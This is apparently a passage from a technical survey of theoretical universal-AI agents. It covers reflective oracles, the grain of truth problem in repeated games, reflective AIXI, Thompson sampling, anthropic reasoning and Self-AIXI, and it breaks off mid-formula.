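For a single machine that queries only itself and always prints something, the proof that a consistent oracle exists takes a few lines. Let $g(a)$ be the probability that the machine prints 1 when the oracle answers 1 with probability $a$, and let the threshold be 1/2. If $g(0) \leq 1/2$, then $a = 0$ is consistent. If $g(1) \geq 1/2$, then $a = 1$ is consistent. Otherwise, $g(0) > 1/2 > g(1)$. If $g$ is also continuous, it equals 1/2 at some $a$ between 0 and 1, and that $a$ is consistent.

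The continuity arises because the machine receives only random answers, never the number $a$ itself. A contrarian could repeat its query 1,001 times and print the opposite of the majority answer. The probability that it prints 1 would then change much more steeply with $a$, but still continuously, and $a = 1/2$ would still be consistent. A machine that could read $a$ directly and print 1 exactly when $a \leq 1/2$ would have no consistent answer.

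For infinitely many machines that query one another, Fallenstein and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem in its infinite-dimensional form. They start with two tables of numbers between 0 and 1. One holds an answer probability for every query, and the other an output probability for every state that a machine can be in. They then define which new tables count as a permissible revision:

- The new answer to a query is 1 if the machine's entry in the output table is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything at all if the two are equal.
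- The new output probability looks one step of computation ahead. If the machine halts, the entry is the digit it prints. If it tosses a coin, the entry is the average over the two resulting states. If it consults the oracle, the entry is again an average, weighted by the answer table.

A pair of tables that is a permissible revision of itself gives a reflective oracle. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if the set of permissible revisions is never empty and contains every average of its members, and if permissibility is preserved in the limit. The set contains these averages because the oracle may randomise at the threshold. If it had to answer 0 or 1 for certain, both answers would be permissible at the threshold but their average would not, and the theorem would not apply.

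John Nash used the same theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Fallenstein and colleagues make the connection exact. Suppose a player has actions 0 and 1, with expected payoffs $u(0)$ and $u(1)$ between 0 and 1. Let $E$ be a machine that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}.$$

This is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. So a player who queries the oracle about $E$ with threshold 1/2 and plays the answer always plays a best action. If every player does this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle meets the reflective conditions on these queries.

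In Matching Pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and score a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The first player's $E$ prints 1 with the probability that the second player chooses heads, and the second player's $E$ prints 1 with the probability that the first chooses tails. The only consistent solution is for each player to toss a fair coin. If both players instead win by matching, each player's $E$ prints 1 with the probability that the other chooses heads, and there are three solutions: both choose heads, both choose tails, or both toss a fair coin. The choice of oracle, rather than the players' own reasoning, determines which of these occurs.

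### Building an oracle from partial ones

The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists, but not how to find one or how uncomputable it would be. Leike and colleagues answered this by constructing one that is limit-computable.

1. List all queries in a fixed order. A $k$-partial oracle gives each of the first $k$ queries a multiple of $2^{-k}$ as its answer probability. For $k = 1$, there is one query with the possible values 0, 1/2 and 1, so there are three partial oracles. For $k = 2$, there are two queries with five values each, so there are 25.
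2. Run machines with the partial oracle for at most $k$ steps. If a machine makes one of the first $k$ queries, lower the probabilities of both answers by a safety margin of $2^{-k}$ and abort the run with the probability left over. If it makes any other query, abort. The resulting output probabilities err only on the low side.
3. Reject the partial oracle if these low estimates already violate one of the two conditions on the first $k$ queries. This check takes finite time, since it involves finitely many machines and steps.
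4. If the partial oracle passes, look for a $(k+1)$-partial oracle that also passes and whose answers to the first $k$ queries differ from the old ones by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If there is none, go back and try another branch.

The safety margin here is the one Wyeth and colleagues use. Leike and colleagues subtract only half as much. Their proof requires that the low estimates never fall from one level to the next, and the smaller margin doesn't guarantee this.

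The contrarian machine shows how the search narrows down an answer. Suppose its query is among the first three and it finishes within three steps. At $k = 3$, the answer probabilities are multiples of 1/8. If the partial oracle assigns 3/4, the machine receives the answer 1 with probability at least 3/4 − 1/8 = 5/8, so it prints 0 with at least that probability. The algorithm rejects 3/4 because this violates the second condition. It accepts 5/8 for now, because 5/8 − 1/8 is exactly 1/2, not more. The only values that pass at this level are 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8. At $k = 4$, they are 7/16, 1/2 and 9/16, and the range keeps halving around 1/2.

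The search can't run out of branches because a true reflective oracle exists by the fixed-point theorem, and at each level $k$, rounding its answers to the nearest multiple of $2^{-k}$ gives a partial oracle that passes. Each level has only finitely many partial oracles, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The first $k$ levels therefore eventually stop changing, but no program can determine when this has happened.

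The limit is reflective because the low estimates rise towards the true output probabilities. If a machine prints 1 with probability above $p$, then from some level on its estimate exceeds $p$ and every partial oracle that passes must answer 1. The same reasoning covers the other condition. Wyeth and colleagues add further checks that make the result a step oracle and extend it from bits to any finite alphabet.

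Limit computability meets the standard that Leike and Hutter set for an ideal agent, but the search is far too slow to use in practice. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* ends by pointing out that the real world contains no reflective oracles. Real predictors that model each other will have to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts they have not yet worked out.

### Why it does not solve the halting problem

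A reflective oracle gives information about the output of every program, but Leike and colleagues proved that no single method of using this information to determine which programs halt works with all reflective oracles. Their argument rules out every limit-computable one.

Suppose a machine with access to a limit-computable reflective oracle $O$ could determine whether any given program halts, with probability greater than 1/2 of being correct in each case. Querying $O$ about this machine with threshold 1/2 would then always return the correct answer. A program that can reliably tell whether programs halt can compute any limit-computable number to a chosen accuracy, because it can check whether the estimates will ever again change by more than a given amount.

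A new contrarian could use this to estimate the probability that $O$ answers 1 to a query about the contrarian itself, to within 1/3, without making that query. It prints 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The procedure is deterministic, so $O$ must answer either 0 or 1 with certainty. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell these apart, so the contrarian always prints the opposite of $O$'s answer, which contradicts the assumption that $O$ is reflective. A similar argument shows that no reflective oracle is computable.

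Some reflective oracles contain the solution to the halting problem. If a machine never prints anything, the oracle may treat it as if it printed a sequence whose $n$th bit records whether the $n$th program halts. Any program could then read that sequence by querying the oracle. By the argument above, no such oracle is limit computable.

### Turning a semimeasure into a probability distribution

With a reflective oracle, one can turn a semimeasure into a full probability distribution without knowing which programs stop producing output. Take the machine from above, which prints 0 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.3, and suppose that the crossover point of a step oracle for this machine is $q = 0.4$. A binary search finds it:

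| Threshold | Answer | Remaining interval for $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3/8 | 1 | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 7/16 | 0 | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

The interval halves with every query and shrinks to 0.4. The completed distribution gives 1 a probability of 0.4 and 0 a probability of 0.6, which add up to 1 and are each at least as high as the machine's own probability for that symbol. Doing this after every history and multiplying the results gives a full probability distribution over infinite sequences, called the completion of $T$. If a threshold equals $q$, the answer is random, but the search still converges to $q$. Under the looser definition of Leike and colleagues, the search may end at a random point in the gap, and they use the average end point as the completed probability.

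A program can also draw a symbol from the completed distribution in finite time. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* gives a procedure in which the program tosses a coin at each step of the search. If the coin lands heads, the program prints the oracle's current answer and stops; otherwise it moves on to the next threshold. The answers 0, 1, 1, 0 in the table are the first binary digits of 0.4. The program prints the $n$th digit with probability $2^{-n}$, so it prints 1 with probability 0.4. It stops after two tosses on average. Because it never runs $T$, it can't get stuck when $T$ does.

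Wyeth and colleagues point out that two programs with the same output probabilities may have different completions, because the oracle can treat their missing probability differently.

### Hypotheses that use the predictor's own forecasts

The completions of all programs that use a given oracle $O$ form a hypothesis class that contains a predictor $\xi^O$ which dominates every member. Programs with access to $O$ can compute the forecasts of $\xi^O$ to any accuracy, so a hypothesis can refer to the forecasts of the predictor that evaluates it. Kusum uses such hypotheses to solve a reflective version of the problem that caused difficulty for joint AIXI, where each even bit copies an arbitrary odd bit.

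One hypothesis in the class gives the correct even bits probability 1 and copies the forecasts of $\xi^O$ for the odd bits. Because it is in the class, $\xi^O$ dominates it. On any sequence that follows the rule, the two give the odd bits the same probabilities, which cancel in the comparison. Dominance then limits the total surprisal of the even bits under $\xi^O$ to a fixed number of bits, which depends on the length of a program for the rule. The forecasts for the even bits therefore approach certainty, whatever process generates the odd ones. The same proof fails for Solomonoff's $M$, because its forecasts are only limit computable, and a hypothesis that copies them need not belong to its class.

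Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give only a range for the next probability, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and rules that involve chance, the case still open for the normalised mixture. Applied to actions and percepts, it implies that $\xi^O$ learns to predict the percepts of any computable environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. If $O$ is limit-computable, the forecasts of $\xi^O$ are no harder to compute than those of $M$. But every hypothesis in the class is now a full probability distribution, so $\xi^O$, like the normalised mixture, gives no probability to the history ending.

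## Reflective AIXI: agents that can model their equals

Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI that consults a reflective oracle. Its hypothesis class includes worlds that contain other agents of the same kind, which solves a problem that the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. They studied players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's moves and starts with a prior over the other players' strategies. The player updates this prior by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every prior contains a grain of truth, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

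The theorem does not supply the priors. Each player's best strategy depends on its own prior, and the other players' priors must give that strategy positive probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to priors over that same class.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both receive 3/4 if they cooperate and 1/4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 and the other player 0. Kalai and Lehrer considered a class of strategies that each cooperate until a fixed date or until the other player defects, and defect forever after. The class also includes a strategy with no date, which cooperates for as long as the other player does.

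For any prior over this class of strategies, the best reply is also in the class. Once either player has defected, the other will defect forever, so the best response is to defect as well. Before that, a player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first. For example, a patient player who is sure that the other will defect from step 10 does best to defect from step 9. Two Bayesian players with such priors therefore either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever.

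Tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. Leike and colleagues point out that if it is added to the class, the best reply is no longer in the class. Suppose each step's reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous one's, and a player gives probability 1/4 to tit-for-tat and nearly all the rest to the strategy that defects from step 2. The player's best plan is to cooperate in step 1, defect in step 2 and then look at what the other player did in step 2. If the other player defected, the player keeps defecting. If the other player cooperated, it is almost certainly playing tit-for-tat, so the player should go back to cooperating. The player then gets reward 0 in step 3, but both cooperate from step 4 on. This plan has an expected total of about 4.03, compared with 3.96 for the best plan that cooperates in both of the first two steps and 3.95 for the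 best plan that defects immediately.

This plan defects first and later returns to cooperation, which neither tit-for-tat nor any strategy with a date would do. Adding it to the class would allow new priors, with new best replies, and so on. Including every possible strategy does not help either because, as Wyeth and colleagues note, there are uncountably many, and no prior can give all of them positive probability. Before reflective oracles, researchers knew only of toy classes that solved the problem.

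### Building the agent

Fallenstein and colleagues defined reflective AIXI in 2015. In their definition, each hypothesis is a program that can consult a fixed reflective oracle $O$, the same one for all hypotheses. The program reads a history and the agent's latest action, then prints the next percept. The oracle completes each program's output probabilities into a full distribution, so every hypothesis is a proper environment.

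To predict, the agent needs the mixture of these environments, updated on its history. Fallenstein and colleagues produce its forecasts by rejection sampling:

1. Draw a program at random according to the prior weights.
2. Calculate the probability that it would have produced the percepts seen so far, and accept it with that probability. Otherwise, start again.
3. Let the accepted program generate the next percept.

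Suppose there are only two programs, with equal prior weight, and they assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the agent's history. The procedure accepts the first program four times as often as the second, as Bayes' rule requires. The procedure is also a program that consults $O$, so the mixture belongs to its own hypothesis class.

Rejection sampling requires prior weights that a program can calculate to any accuracy. Leike and colleagues also allow weights that a program can only approximate from below, such as $2^{-K}$. Write $\nu(h)$ for the probability that environment $\nu$ gives to the percepts in history $h$, given the actions in it. Their mixture predicts percept $e$ after action $a$ with probability

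$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi^O(h)}\,\nu(e \mid ha),$$

where $\xi^O$ is the oracle's completion of $\xi$. The definition refers to itself, but only through the shorter history $h$, so it is not circular. Completion never lowers a probability. Multiplying both sides by $\xi^O(h)$ therefore gives

$$\xi^O(hae) \;\geq\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(hae) \;\geq\; w_\nu\,\nu(hae),$$

so $\xi^O$ dominates every environment in the class.

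The agent must also choose actions. With the oracle's help, a program can calculate the expected reward of each action to any accuracy, because discounting limits how much the distant future can matter. But if two actions have exactly the same value, a program that compares them digit by digit never finishes, so reflective AIXI asks the oracle to compare the two values, with the same kind of query that finds best replies in one-round games. If the actions tie, the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. An agent with more than two actions compares them in pairs and keeps the best so far.

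The agent's whole policy is therefore a program that consults $O$. If $O$ is limit computable, so is the policy. Leike and Hutter proved that the policy of ordinary AIXI is not. When several such agents play a game, the rules and the other agents together form, for each agent, a single program that consults $O$. Each agent has this program among its hypotheses, with positive weight. The hypothesis does not mark any part of the program as an agent. MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes other agents as "a non-distinguished part" of the environment.

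Reflective AIXI is a repair in the sense used here because it changes only the hypothesis class. It removes only one of AIXI's four failures. The agent still treats its action as an input from outside, so MIRI describes such agents as causal decision theorists. If two identical reflective AIXIs play the prisoner's dilemma once, defecting earns each of them 1/4 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. To compare defection with cooperation, each agent queries the oracle about a machine that prints 1 with probability (1/4 + 1)/2 = 5/8, so every reflective oracle must recommend defection. Both agents receive 1/4, although each could have inferred that its copy would make the same choice.

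### From known opponents to learning

Leike and colleagues first considered players who know one another's programs. They proved that in any game that a program with access to $O$ can run, the players have strategies that are each optimal given the others. Each player's program contains the code of every player, including its own. It finds its best reply by querying the oracle about the other players instead of running their code, so it always finishes. These strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every player would also respond optimally to moves that nobody makes. In a computable game, the strategies are limit computable.

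A setting in which players have to learn one another's strategies is closer to the problem Kalai and Lehrer studied. Leike and colleagues stated that the 1993 theorem applies immediately to Bayesian players in a known repeated game, provided that they all know the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, point out that it neither proved this nor defined the class of strategies the theorem needs. They also show that players do not have to know that the others are Bayesian.

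Their own proof uses the class of all strategies that a program can compute using $O$. They construct a mixture $\zeta$ that belongs to this class and dominates every strategy in it. Like the program for the mixture over environments, the program for $\zeta$ contains its own code, so it can query the oracle about its own past probabilities without running itself. Each player then models each opponent as $\zeta$ and plays a best reply. That reply is also in the class, so $\zeta$ gives it positive weight, and Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, play eventually stays close to that of an equilibrium where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone.

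Most of the newer paper makes explicit what the earlier one had left implicit (Wyeth 2025, *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*). But the theorem for Bayesian players is new, and it gives a reason, missing from classical game theory, for playing a Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues see no reason why a player who does not know the others' strategies should start with equilibrium play. Someone whose opponent in rock, paper, scissors usually chooses rock, for example, should choose paper rather than pick each option a third of the time. According to the theorem, Bayesian players reach equilibrium after they have learned about each other.

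### Why Bayesian players toss coins

If the players in repeated Matching Pennies discount the future so steeply that little beyond the current round matters, the theorem implies that they will come close to tossing fair coins, which is the only equilibrium of a single round. This is surprising because a Bayesian agent can always choose an action with the highest expected reward, so it never needs to randomise.

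Suppose the first player, who wins if the coins match, kept choosing heads with probability 0.6. The second player would learn this and choose tails every time. The first player would then learn that and switch to tails every time, which contradicts the assumption that it kept choosing heads with probability 0.6. Both players learn in this way because their mixtures dominate the strategies they face, so their forecasts must become accurate. The same reasoning rules out any other lasting bias, since the other player would learn to exploit it.

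A player randomises only if its forecast of the other's choice is exactly 1/2, since any difference makes one side better. The oracle makes such ties possible. Every mixture includes programs that sometimes print nothing, and the oracle determines how to divide their missing probability between heads and tails. Wyeth and colleagues argue that this gives the oracle enough control over the forecasts to make the two values equal. The player then asks the oracle which side is better and receives a random answer. It gains nothing by randomising, since always choosing heads would give it the same expected reward. Such a deterministic strategy exists mathematically, but a program with access to the oracle typically cannot compute it.

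### Two impossibility results

Several theorems had suggested that no large class could solve the grain of truth problem. In 1997 and 2005, the economist John Nachbar studied a family of repeated games that includes Matching Pennies. He proved that no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others' actions.
- Caution and symmetry: the class also contains simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions swapped.
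- Purity: for every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one in the class that only ever takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has an approximately best reply in the class.

Reflective AIXI's class violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a contrarian strategy that goes through a list of all programs that can consult the oracle. At step $t$, it uses the oracle to predict the $t$th program's next action and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, and at its step the oracle's answer is certain, so the contrarian strategy has no chance of taking the same action. Thus no deterministic strategy in the class can always stick to actions that the contrarian strategy might take.

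The players' randomness comes from the oracle's answers to questions that have no consistent fixed answer, and no program can remove it. Purity would seem harmless if a randomising player instead tossed a coin to choose among several definite plans, because any one of those plans would do as a deterministic substitute.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young instead changed each payoff in a game by a tiny random amount, drawn from a continuous range. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value, and after such a change the probability of an exact tie is zero. The players therefore choose deterministically. Either they fail to predict each other, or one predicts the other and does not exploit this. Foster and Young concluded that, with probability one, the players never learn to predict each other and never reach an equilibrium.

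Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their class of games is countable. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, even with a given oracle, so a game with randomly perturbed payoffs almost certainly lies outside the class. If the payoffs are computable, the oracle can adjust the forecasts to produce the necessary ties, as above.

This reply is less satisfying than the one to Nachbar because it relies on the oracle encoding the payoffs exactly. One could draw the payoffs first and then choose an oracle that encodes them, since every distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. But the players would then share a source of beliefs that already contains the random changes to both players' payoffs. Foster and Young's theorem still limits players whose beliefs were fixed before the payoffs were drawn.

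### Traps in unknown games

A grain of truth is enough for convergence in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where players know which game they are playing, but not for reflective AIXI in its general form, which does not even know that there are other players.

Leike and colleagues give an example with two agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing it. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second one third. Each could win every round, the first by always choosing heads and the second by repeating tails, tails, heads. But each has a dogmatic prior, under which any departure from its routine will probably lead to a state with no reward ever again. If this probability is 90%, the expected reward from departing is at most 0.1 per round, well below what either agent already earns. Neither ever departs,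 so neither collects any evidence against this belief.

Both agents predict their own percepts accurately and maximise expected reward under a prior that contains the true environment, yet they never approach an equilibrium. This cannot happen in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where the players know that no choice in Matching Pennies has permanent consequences.

The problem comes from AIXI's prior, and the oracle does not reduce it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) traced such behaviour to unlucky or malicious choices of universal machine. Invariance theorems limit the harm that such a choice can do to Solomonoff's predictor, but no known theorem does this for AIXI. Reflective AIXI's class contains every computable environment, including all the traps, and its weights also depend on a universal machine.

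Leike and Hutter also found that some apparent guarantees of AIXI's quality are empty. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including AIXI, because for any two policies that act differently after some history, some environment rewards only the first one's action at that point. Another measure, Legg-Hutter intelligence, averages a policy's reward over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight. It is entirely subjective, because the ranking of policies depends on which universal machine is used to define simplicity.

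### What Thompson sampling gains and loses

Thompson sampling restores convergence. An agent using it draws an environment at random and acts as if that environment were the true one, then repeats the process. It must act on each draw long enough to cover most of the discounted future, so that it can test plans whose rewards come late. Leike and colleagues proved that if every agent does this, then in any computable game, whether or not the agents know the game, the probability that each agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best reply goes to 1. With a limit-computable oracle, the agents' strategies are also limit computable.

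The equilibrium is weaker than the subgame perfect equilibrium that players reach when they know each other's programs. Agents do not learn how others would respond to moves that nobody makes, so their plans for those situations may be poor.

Wyeth and colleagues found that the theorem also needs a condition on the prior. The simplicity weights $2^{-K}$ add up to less than 1, so an attempt to draw an environment may fail, and the agent would get stuck. This shortfall doesn't matter for a Bayesian mixture, which only needs dominance, but it matters for Thompson sampling, which needs weights to draw from. Leike and colleagues had called it unimportant. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but nobody has shown that the results would add up to 1. The theorem therefore requires a prior with computable weights that sum to 1, such as $2^{-i}$ for the $i$th program on a list.

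The two-lever example shows how Thompson sampling escapes a dogmatic prior and what it risks. In the modified version, pulling B in $\nu_1$ ends all reward, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls A forever. A Thompson sampler pulls A if it draws $\nu_1$, which has weight 1/2, and B otherwise. Pulling A doesn't change the weights, so until the sampler pulls B, each draw has an even chance of leading it to do so. The chance that it hasn't pulled B after ten draws is 1/1024.

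The sampler soon earns 1 per cycle instead of 0.4 if $\nu_2$ is true, but ends up earning nothing if $\nu_1$ is true. Averaged over the prior, its long-run reward is 0.375 per cycle, less than the cautious agent's 0.4, so caution is the better choice in this case even though it prevents learning.

Yet the sampler counts as asymptotically optimal in all three environments, because the definition compares the agent's expected future reward with the most that any policy could obtain from the same point. Once the agent has fallen into a trap, no policy can obtain any reward, so the difference is zero. The convergence theorem for games has the same limitation. It guarantees that Thompson samplers will eventually respond well to one another in whatever situation they have reached, even if their own earlier actions ruined it.

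### Which oracle?

Fully defining a reflective AIXI requires choosing an oracle as well as a universal machine. When a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle can determine which one the players reach. The choice makes no difference in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it can in many other games, including nearly all games that require coordination. The convergence theorems guarantee that the players reach an equilibrium, but it may not be a good one.

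All the results about games also assume that every player consults the same oracle. Suppose two agents each win if they both choose the same side of a coin. With the first agent's oracle, both choose heads, and with the second agent's oracle, both choose tails. Each agent is certain that they will match, but the first chooses heads and the second chooses tails. They are not guaranteed to learn from this, because each agent's hypotheses are limited to what it can compute with its own oracle. The other agent's strategy may lie outside that class, in which case the grain of truth problem returns in its original form.

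Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players. They suggest it might be reasonable for cooperative systems, such as members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent that uses the same oracle to model itself and its world. The world then need not contain an oracle, because the agent's class of environments includes every computable one.

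### The cost of finding oneself

An agent that can represent its equals may also have to work out which of them it is. A hypothesis must generate the percepts of one particular agent, so it has to specify a world and a position in that world. The shortest program that does this may well describe the world and then the position. Nobody has proved this, but it leads to definite answers in anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers should infer from their own existence and situation.

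The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a machine that tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world. On tails, it creates one man, with a black beard, in a dark room. On heads, it creates two men in separate dark rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each man knows the set-up. Suppose a reflective AIXI is in one of the rooms, and describing everything except the coin and the room takes $n$ bits.

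| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Probability in the dark | Probability after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, black beard | $n + 1$ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads, black beard | $n + 2$ | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads, white beard | $n + 2$ | 1/4 | 0 |

The heads world contains two possible positions, but specifying each one takes one more bit, and these effects cancel. In general, picking out one of $N$ similar agents takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, which reduces the weight of each position by a factor of $N$. A world therefore gains no probability from having more inhabitants. This reasoning follows what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, that one should think of oneself as a random member of a group of observers in the actual world. The rival self-indication assumption gives more weight to worlds with more observers, and would give tails a probability of 1/3 in the dark.

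Reflective AIXI departs from the self-sampling assumption by treating positions with shorter descriptions as more likely. In a building with a million identical rooms, a typical room number takes about 20 bits to specify, but "the first room" takes far fewer. An agent that didn't know which room it was in would therefore consider itself much more likely to be in the first room than in any given typical room.

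Critics of the self-sampling assumption say that it supports absurd predictions. In another of Bostrom's examples, a serpent tells Eve that if she becomes pregnant, she will have billions of descendants. The serpent argues that it would then be an extraordinary coincidence for her to be one of the first two humans, so she can safely assume that she won't become pregnant. A reflective AIXI in Eve's place would reject this argument if it already knew who it was. Specifying Eve's position takes the same number of bits whether or not billions of people come after her, so her chance of pregnancy doesn't change.

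The answer becomes less clear if the agent cannot tell itself apart from agents that its decision may create. Suppose an agent can press a button for a reward of 1. If the original agent presses its button, it also loses 10 and creates 19 copies of itself with the same memories. Each copy has a button that gives a reward of 1 and does nothing else. Assume that all 20 positions have descriptions of the same length.

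If agents of this design press the button, the copies exist, and the agent has only a 1/20 chance of being the original. Pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10/20 = 0.5, so the agent presses. If agents of this design do not press, the copies exist only in worlds where something interfered with the original's choice, and describing the interference takes many extra bits. The agent is then almost certainly the original, so pressing would be worth about −9 and it refrains. Both outcomes are consistent, as is a third in which the agent presses with probability 9/19 and is exactly indifferent. The oracle determines which one occurs. The agent cannot settle the matter by treating its decision to press as evidence that it is a copy, because its hypotheses still take its action as an input.

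## Self-AIXI and self-reflective AIXI: agents unsure of their own next move

Reflective AIXI can predict other agents of its own kind, but when it plans, it assumes it will pick the best action at every later step. But people, as Wyeth and colleagues point out, make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI that shares this uncertainty. It chooses only its next action and assigns probabilities to all the later ones.

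### Replacing planning with self-prediction

AIXI searches every possible future before each action, then discards the results. Programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which play board games, also search ahead, but they train a neural network to predict the moves that the search recommends, so later searches start from better guesses. In 2023, *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, introduced Self-AIXI as a theoretical ideal of this process, an agent that relies on learning its own policy instead of planning.

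Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures. The mixture $\xi$ over environments works as it does in AIXI. The other mixture, $\zeta$, covers a class of policies and predicts the agent's own actions:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Bayes' rule updates these weights too, but only actions change them, and only percepts change the weights of the environments.

Let $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, $\xi$ generates the percepts, and $\zeta$ generates all later actions. Self-AIXI is the policy

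$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a).$$

AIXI's formula takes a maximum at every cycle, while Self-AIXI's takes one only for the current action and averages after that. Each choice is at least as good as the behaviour $\zeta$ predicts, and $\zeta$ then learns from the improved action.

Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a computable approximation of AIXI, which estimates an action's value by simulating possible futures. In the original version, the simulated agent acts at random after the first few steps. In the new version, it instead follows a learned model of the agent's own behaviour. Each version played five simple games for 10,000 steps. The self-predicting version ended with a higher average reward in three games, for example 0.5 against −0.29 in one where the player must listen for a tiger behind one of two doors. The other two showed no significant difference.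 Both versions still searched ahead, so the experiment suggests that self-prediction can make search more efficient, but it did not test an agent that does no planning.

### The convergence theorem and its gaps

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The theorem requires two assumptions.

The first is that the policy class contains $\pi_S$ itself. The mixture $\zeta$ then dominates $\pi_S$, so the agent learns to predict its own actions in the same way that Solomonoff's predictor learns a sequence. Once these predictions are accurate, the agent can gain little by taking a different action from the one $\zeta$ predicts and then continuing as predicted.

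Catt and colleagues did not construct a class that meets this assumption. Adding $\pi_S$ to a class changes $\zeta$, which may change $\pi_S$. Wyeth and colleagues met the assumption with the class they had used for the grain of truth problem, which consists of all policies that a program can compute using a reflective oracle. This class contains $\pi_S$ for the same reason it contains reflective AIXI's policy. In the more general version of the result, the environments use the same oracle as the policies.

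The second assumption limits how much a single bad action could increase the agent's shortfall. The shortfall $\Delta(h)$ after history $h$ is the best achievable expected reward minus the expected reward if $\zeta$ chooses every action. If rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the shortfall after the worst action must, on average, be less than $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall after the agent's actual action. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is about 1.11 times.

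Catt and colleagues call such a policy "sensible off-policy" and conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies the condition except in some exotic classes. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) calls the condition inscrutable and objects that it essentially assumes the conclusion. A simple example supports this objection.

### Sink or swim

The example comes from a researcher who writes under the name Diffractor. An agent lives on an island and wants to reach a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

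Suppose the agent knows that it receives a reward of 0.5 per cycle on the first island, including the cycle in which it jumps. It also knows that from the next cycle on, it will receive 1 per cycle if it swims and 0 if it sinks. If we scale discounted totals to run from 0 to 1, staying is worth 0.5, reaching the far island 1 and drowning 0.

AIXI jumps, because its formula assumes that it will choose to swim. Self-AIXI has to predict whether it will. If it gives swimming probability $q$, jumping is worth

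$$0.5(1-\gamma) + \gamma q,$$

which is more than 0.5 only if $q$ is more than 0.5. An agent with $q = 0.4$ stays where it is. If someone pushed it in, it would swim, since swimming would then be its next action and clearly the better choice. But it never jumps, so it never finds this out. Meanwhile, it predicts its own behaviour perfectly, because it expects to stay on the island and does.

For $\gamma = 0.9$, the best plan is worth 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95, so the agent's shortfall on the island is 0.45. In the water, its shortfall would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The ratio of the water shortfall to the island shortfall is about 1.33, above the limit of $1/\gamma \approx 1.11$. In general, the shortfall is $0.5\gamma$ on the island and $1-q$ in the water, so the ratio exceeds $1/\gamma$ whenever $q$ is below 0.5. In this example, the condition rules out every agent that stays on the island by mistake.

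The value of $q$ depends on whether the agent treats jumping as evidence about its own policy. Suppose it gives weight 0.7 to a policy that never jumps and would sink if it were in the water, and weight 0.3 to a policy that jumps and swims. If the agent doesn't update these weights on the jump, $q$ is 0.3 and it stays. If it does update them, $q$ is 1 and it jumps, because only the second policy ever jumps. Wyeth and colleagues found that one formula in the original paper leaves out this update, which, taken literally, would make Self-AIXI a kind of causal decision theorist for its next action. They use the version with the update, which fits the rest of the paper and makes the agent an evidential decision theorist.

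### One mixture for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI still divides its beliefs into a theory of itself and a theory of the world. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI uses a single mixture over complete histories, as joint AIXI does, but all its hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle. The agent chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i \geq t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h a\Big],$$

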